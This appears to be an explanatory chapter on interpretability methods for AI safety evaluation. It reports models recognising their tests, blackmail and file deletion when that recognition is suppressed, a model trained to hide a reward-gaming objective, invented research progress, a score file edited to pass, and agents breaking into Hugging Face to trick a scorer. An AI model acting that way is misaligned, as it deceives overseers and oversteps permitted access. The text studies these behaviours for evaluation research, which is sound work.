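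These controls make it hard to dismiss the successes as lucky guesses, but the model failed about four times out of five. In one failure, after the researchers had injected "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and then added that the ocean remained calm. When they asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected the injection and named the concept. The model may have invented its descriptions of how the thought felt.

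In an experiment closer to what a user wants from an explanation, researchers inserted the word "bread" into one of a model's replies, where it made no sense, and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model answered that the word was an accident. When the researchers also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity from before that reply, it answered that the word was intentional. This suggests that its answer depended on that earlier activity and not just on the text. The experiment also shows that such a report can be wrong, since the researchers had chosen the word.

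Reporting one strong concept is also much easier than explaining a decision. To explain how it added 36 and 59, Claude would have had to notice two paths and how they combined, and these experiments don't show that it could.

### What a user can infer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to repair or replace her boiler, and mentions that she is inclined to replace it. The chatbot recommends a new one because the boiler is 18 years old, spare parts are hard to find, and a modern boiler would use less gas. She can check each of these reasons without knowing anything about the model. If they are true and relevant, they support the recommendation.

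She can't infer that these reasons produced the recommendation. The chatbot may have been going along with her stated preference, and the hint tests suggest that it often wouldn't mention this. If she asks whether her opinion influenced it, its answer will be unreliable for the same reason. Some chatbots let users see the chain of thought, which is worth reading because it may mention an influence that the final answer leaves out. She has good reason to discount the advice if the chain of thought mentions that the user seems to want a new boiler, but she can conclude very little if her preference doesn't appear there.

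Unlike most refused loan applicants, she can run the model again. She can start a new conversation, describe the same boiler, and say that she would rather repair it, or give no preference. She should try each version several times, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If the recommendation follows her preference, she knows that her preference affected it, whatever reasons the chatbot gives. If it stays the same, she can rule out that influence but not others, such as an advertisement for boilers in the model's training text.

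## Looking inside a language model before release: explanations for safety evaluators

A chatbot user who suspects that her opinion swayed the answer can ask again without mentioning that opinion. A safety evaluator has a similar but harder problem, because she wants to know whether a model that behaves well in her tests will still behave well after release. If it behaves well because it recognises the tests, she can't find out by running more of them.

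Suppose an evaluator gives a model access to a company's email and a chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct, and the model refuses in all 100 versions of the scenario. It may be consistently disposed to refuse, or it may have noticed that the scenario looks artificial, and its answers could be identical in both cases. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), a report on that model's safety tests, notes that models rarely take harmful actions when they say they are in a test. The evaluator could discard every run in which the model says this, but its chain of thought can omit a suspicion just as it can omit a hint, so she also needs to look inside the model.

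### Sparse autoencoders

A language model computes a long list of numbers for every token at each layer. A person can't interpret these numbers directly because each one helps represent many different concepts. Researchers assume that each list is roughly the sum of a few patterns from a much larger collection, and that many of these patterns represent a concept, such as fiction or email. They call these patterns *features*, using the word for something inside the model rather than an input such as income.

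A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a collection of these patterns. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activity at one layer. Call one such list of numbers x.
2. The first half of the autoencoder turns x into a strength fᵢ for each feature i. A strength can't be negative, and most should be zero.
3. The second half multiplies each feature's pattern dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant list b, to get a reconstruction x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
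4. Training adjusts both halves to make the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the strengths, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and the number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the activity is just two numbers, 3 and 4, and the collection has three patterns: (1, 0) for fiction, (0, 1) for email and (0.6, 0.8) for tests. Fiction at strength 3 and email at strength 4 reconstruct the activity exactly, but so does the test pattern alone at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so the autoencoder uses the second. The penalty also distorts the result a little. The total of error and penalty is lowest at strength 4.95, because lowering the strength from 5 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. *Improving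 Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, describes an autoencoder redesigned to reduce such side effects.

The example also shows a more basic problem. The autoencoder produced the test pattern because it gave the shortest description of the activity, but the language model may have used fiction and email separately. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who published a large set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, sensibly call the features "seemingly interpretable".

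### Testing a label

The patterns that training produces, called features, come without labels, so researchers label a feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest and the words it makes the model more likely to write. One feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strong on false statements and made-up terms, and it made words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. Anthropic's researchers labelled it "fake or suspicious content". They wrote the labels for the features that interested them most and had a language model write the rest.

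A label like this is a guess, like the guess of "snow" by the students who saw the highlighted patch under the wolf. Researchers can test it by adding some of the pattern to the model's activity at every token to amplify the feature, or subtracting some to suppress it, and letting the model continue. If the label is right, suppressing "fake or suspicious content" should make the model more likely to treat an artificial scenario as real.

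A small change to a feature has no visible effect, while a large one makes the model write nonsense. A moderate change may alter the model's behaviour simply by damaging the model, so researchers also suppress random features by the same amount, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays. If only the labelled feature has the predicted effect, that is good evidence that it influences the behaviour, though the label could still be too narrow or too broad.

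### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features contributed to one another, from the prompt to a single output. It is used to trace how a model combined several features to reach an answer, which suppressing one feature doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to find the two paths by which Claude added 36 and 59.

To draw one, the researchers first build a *replacement model*. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the other part processes the information at each token. The researchers replace this second part with sparse features trained to imitate it. They keep the attention but fix it at the settings it had when the original model processed the prompt. Software can then calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight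 of the connection. For example, a feature for "Austin" might receive 6 units from "Texas" and 3 from "capital". The software removes the smallest contributions to make the graph readable.

The replacement model never matches the original exactly, so the researchers add error terms to make up the difference. If "Austin" gets another unit from an error term, the graph shows that something else contributed but not what it was. Because the attention is fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model moved information from one token to another. This could matter in a safety test, where the evaluator may want to know why a model attended to one suspicious email and ignored the others.

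An attribution graph is therefore an explanation of the replacement model. Researchers have to intervene in the real model to find out whether the explanation also holds there, as they did when they replaced "Texas" with "California" and got "Sacramento". Each graph also covers only one prompt, and most of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried did not yield a satisfying explanation. An evaluator judging a model's behaviour in thousands of situations can use graphs to examine a few suspicious answers, but not to conclude that the whole model is safe.

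### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognise its tests?

Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with sparse autoencoder features before releasing it, and believes this was the first such audit of a leading model. During training, the model had become more likely to write that it was being tested. The researchers compared an early version with the final one to see which features had become more active. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most in scenarios designed to elicit harmful behavior. There was little change on ordinary documents.

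For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the activity of features for fake content only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, and found that it had increased. This increase could not have come from the model writing "this looks like a test", which would naturally activate those features.

They then suppressed ten features related to fiction, simulations and tests, as well as four patterns that they had made without an autoencoder. They made one of these patterns by recording the model's activity on the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting its activity on the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

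| Scenarios | How often the model normally said it was a test | Harmful actions normally | Harmful actions with a pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to act badly (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the first set of scenarios, suppressing any of the patterns made the model less likely to say it was being tested. Ten random features had a smaller effect and never led to a harmful action. This is good evidence that the ten labelled features did more than disturb the model. It is weaker evidence for the other four patterns, because the researchers matched the random features in strength only to the labelled ones.

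In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had been sharing a company's techniques with students, and it could delete the files that proved this. It normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the test-related patterns, it finished its routine work and deleted the files. This suggests the model had partly relied on recognising the test without saying so. But it did so without discussing whether it should delete the files, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves in these scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that suppressing the pattern may simply have made the model worse at reasoning.

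They also consider whether their patterns combined test recognition with something about ethics, so that suppressing one also suppressed the other. They think this is unlikely, because the sentences they used did not mention good or bad behaviour, but they can't rule it out.

A model may work differently when researchers are not interfering with it, so Anthropic also collected 1,000 responses from the early version without suppressing anything. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance. Test recognition therefore probably makes some difference to ordinary behaviour, but these features explain little of that behaviour.

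Anthropic concludes that some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in these tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. Even under the suppression that worsened its behaviour most, it acted badly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the second. The comparison may understate the improvement, since the older model was tested without suppression. But an evaluator may also need to know whether the new model behaves well enough, which a comparison with the old one can't show.

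Anthropic has since repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 5. In the model's 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that it says it is in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far. If a model can distinguish the two this well, a perfect test record is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

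### Words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with each token in Claude's vocabulary and finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later on. With a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, researchers find a pattern first and then look for a word to describe it.

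The method uses gradients, as the earliest heat maps did. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activity at that layer for one token, and h_final is the activity at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The researchers average the gradient over 1,000 prompts so that it reflects the activity's usual effect on what the model writes, rather than its effect in one text. They then multiply the current activity by J and use the model's own final step to turn the result into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short, readable list. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of gradients.

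When researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens's list of words included "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This shows that the lens had detected a step the model used to reach its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues then applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario. The model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. As it read, the lists included "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers suppressed the patterns for 28 such words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180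 runs, or 7%.

In most of the other 167 runs, the model refused on ethical grounds, for example that blackmail is wrong whatever situation the model is in. This agrees with the system card's result. Recognising the test explains part of the good behaviour, but most of it remains when the model doesn't recognise the test, at least in a scenario as artificial as this one.

The lens can also suggest a motive for a suspicious answer. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its safety research teams. The model did not mention the results and reported made-up research progress instead. While the model was reading the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for an attempt to manipulate it. Without the lens, an evaluator might conclude that the model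 left them out to protect Anthropic's reputation, which would be a more worrying motive. Suspecting manipulation still doesn't excuse the invented progress.

In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score. As it wrote the false numbers, the lens listed "manipulation". An evaluator could have caught the edit by reading the model's actions. The lens adds evidence that the edit was not a mistake, but a single word can't establish intent. "Manipulation" might also appear if the model were processing a possible accusation of manipulation.

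### A model with a known secret

When researchers examine an ordinary model, they don't know what is hidden in it, if anything, so they can't tell whether a method has missed something. Marks and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a secret objective into a model. It learned that the systems that score models' answers during training have certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. It also learned to satisfy these biases and conceal this from users.

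Marks and colleagues used the model in an auditing game to compare two kinds of access. Teams tried to discover the model's objective. An auditor with black-box access can only give the model prompts and read its answers, as a customer can. An auditor with white-box access can also examine the model's internal activity. Chocolate in one banana bread recipe is no reason to suspect a hidden objective, so a black-box auditor has to notice that chocolate appears in too many recipes, find other habits that seem unrelated, and work out what they have in common.

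Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. At the start of the model's answers, the lens ranked "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt, including ordinary requests such as multiplying 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. An older method, which does not use the averaged gradients, found neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

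This is a strong result for the lens, but the researchers knew the secret and had chosen the two words in advance. An auditor who didn't know it would see "reward" and "bias" in a list with words such as "assistant" and "chat", and would have to realise that those two mattered. Similarly, copyright tags and aeroplane padding were easy to recognise as faults once someone had pointed them out. Researchers had also deliberately trained the objective into the model, and one that develops by accident might be harder to put into words.

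### What these methods miss

Finding a hidden objective is a practical task, and sparse autoencoders have done poorly on some practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using requests that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. The probes did better and needed little computation. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

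In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got a similar result. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for finding shortcuts and poor-quality data, but simpler methods did about as well.

These results are a good reason to use a probe if an evaluator knows what she is looking for and has labelled examples, but she doesn't always have them. Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 started from the features that had changed most, with no labelled examples of test recognition. However, the researchers already suspected test recognition because the model had been mentioning tests more often, and four of the patterns they suppressed came from simple pairs of prompts. The autoencoder may have been helpful without being necessary. By Guo, Ustun and Hullman's standard, the evaluator should ask what the autoencoder adds to her decision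 beyond what these simpler methods provide.

The features may also not be the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. A real model's activity may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against.

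A suppression experiment can still be sound if autoencoders miss most features, because it needs only one feature that affects the behaviour. Failing to find a feature is much harder to interpret. Anthropic found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training, and says this doesn't rule out strategic deception. The result is only weak reassurance if an autoencoder can miss nine features out of ten.

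The Jacobian lens also has large gaps. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the patterns the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity and cover only a few dozen concepts at a time. The standard version finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. When the researchers removed these patterns from Claude, it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps. The patterns therefore matter more than their share of the activity suggests. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour the model has practised enough could become automatic and bypass these patterns, as grammar does. An evaluator would then see nothing unusual in the lens's lists.

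### Developers who inspect their own models

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, designed many of the tests, chose which features to suppress and by how much, and then released the model. Its researchers looked for suppression strengths that made the effects as visible as possible. They also published results unflattering to the model, which counts in their favour. But outsiders can't repeat the experiments without access to the model's internal activity, and they can't tell whether other experiments had worse results.

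Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens and published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on a model with public weights. This is evidence that the method works on more than one company's models, but it can't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude. Journalists faced a similar limit when they could test Rotterdam's welfare model on their own computers but had to rely on city staff for figures on Amsterdam's.

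### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

An evaluator may also have to explain a model's behaviour after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing answers seemed to be a lesser goal.

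The evidence is mostly text that the agents wrote. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original chains of thought, although most lacked a small part of the agent's activity and some seem to stop early. For the question of motive, it looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and had other AI agents list every reason they could find:

| Reason in the chain of thought | Agents (out of 100) |
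|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to a task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that they had to attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want earlier records to see how the scorer had judged them.

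METR's conclusion fits the agents' situation. Many were confident that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no proper solution to steal. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they reached their answer. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The agents' chains of thought may be more candid than most. METR found that the agents didn't seem interested in manipulating them, although they expected the scorer to check their actions, and OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. But a sincere chain of thought can still leave out a reason, as the hint tests showed, and the wish to help other agents may be an example. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers" as one reason agents joined, yet the analysts found it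 in only 21 of the 100. Either the analysts missed it in many cases, or METR's impression came from other agents and other parts of the transcripts.

The analysis is also uncertain. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. For the analysis it used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and found that the model often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but can't rule them out. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though METR says the report discloses any removals that were important to the conclusions.

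Nearly all of these 100 agents wrote about the scorer, solutions, or both, which is enough to show that most were trying to get an advantage in the test. The evidence is much weaker on whether the scorer or the solutions mattered more. METR could not settle this by experiment, for instance by giving the agents full details of the scorer and checking whether they still attacked Hugging Face, because most of them were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down after the incident.
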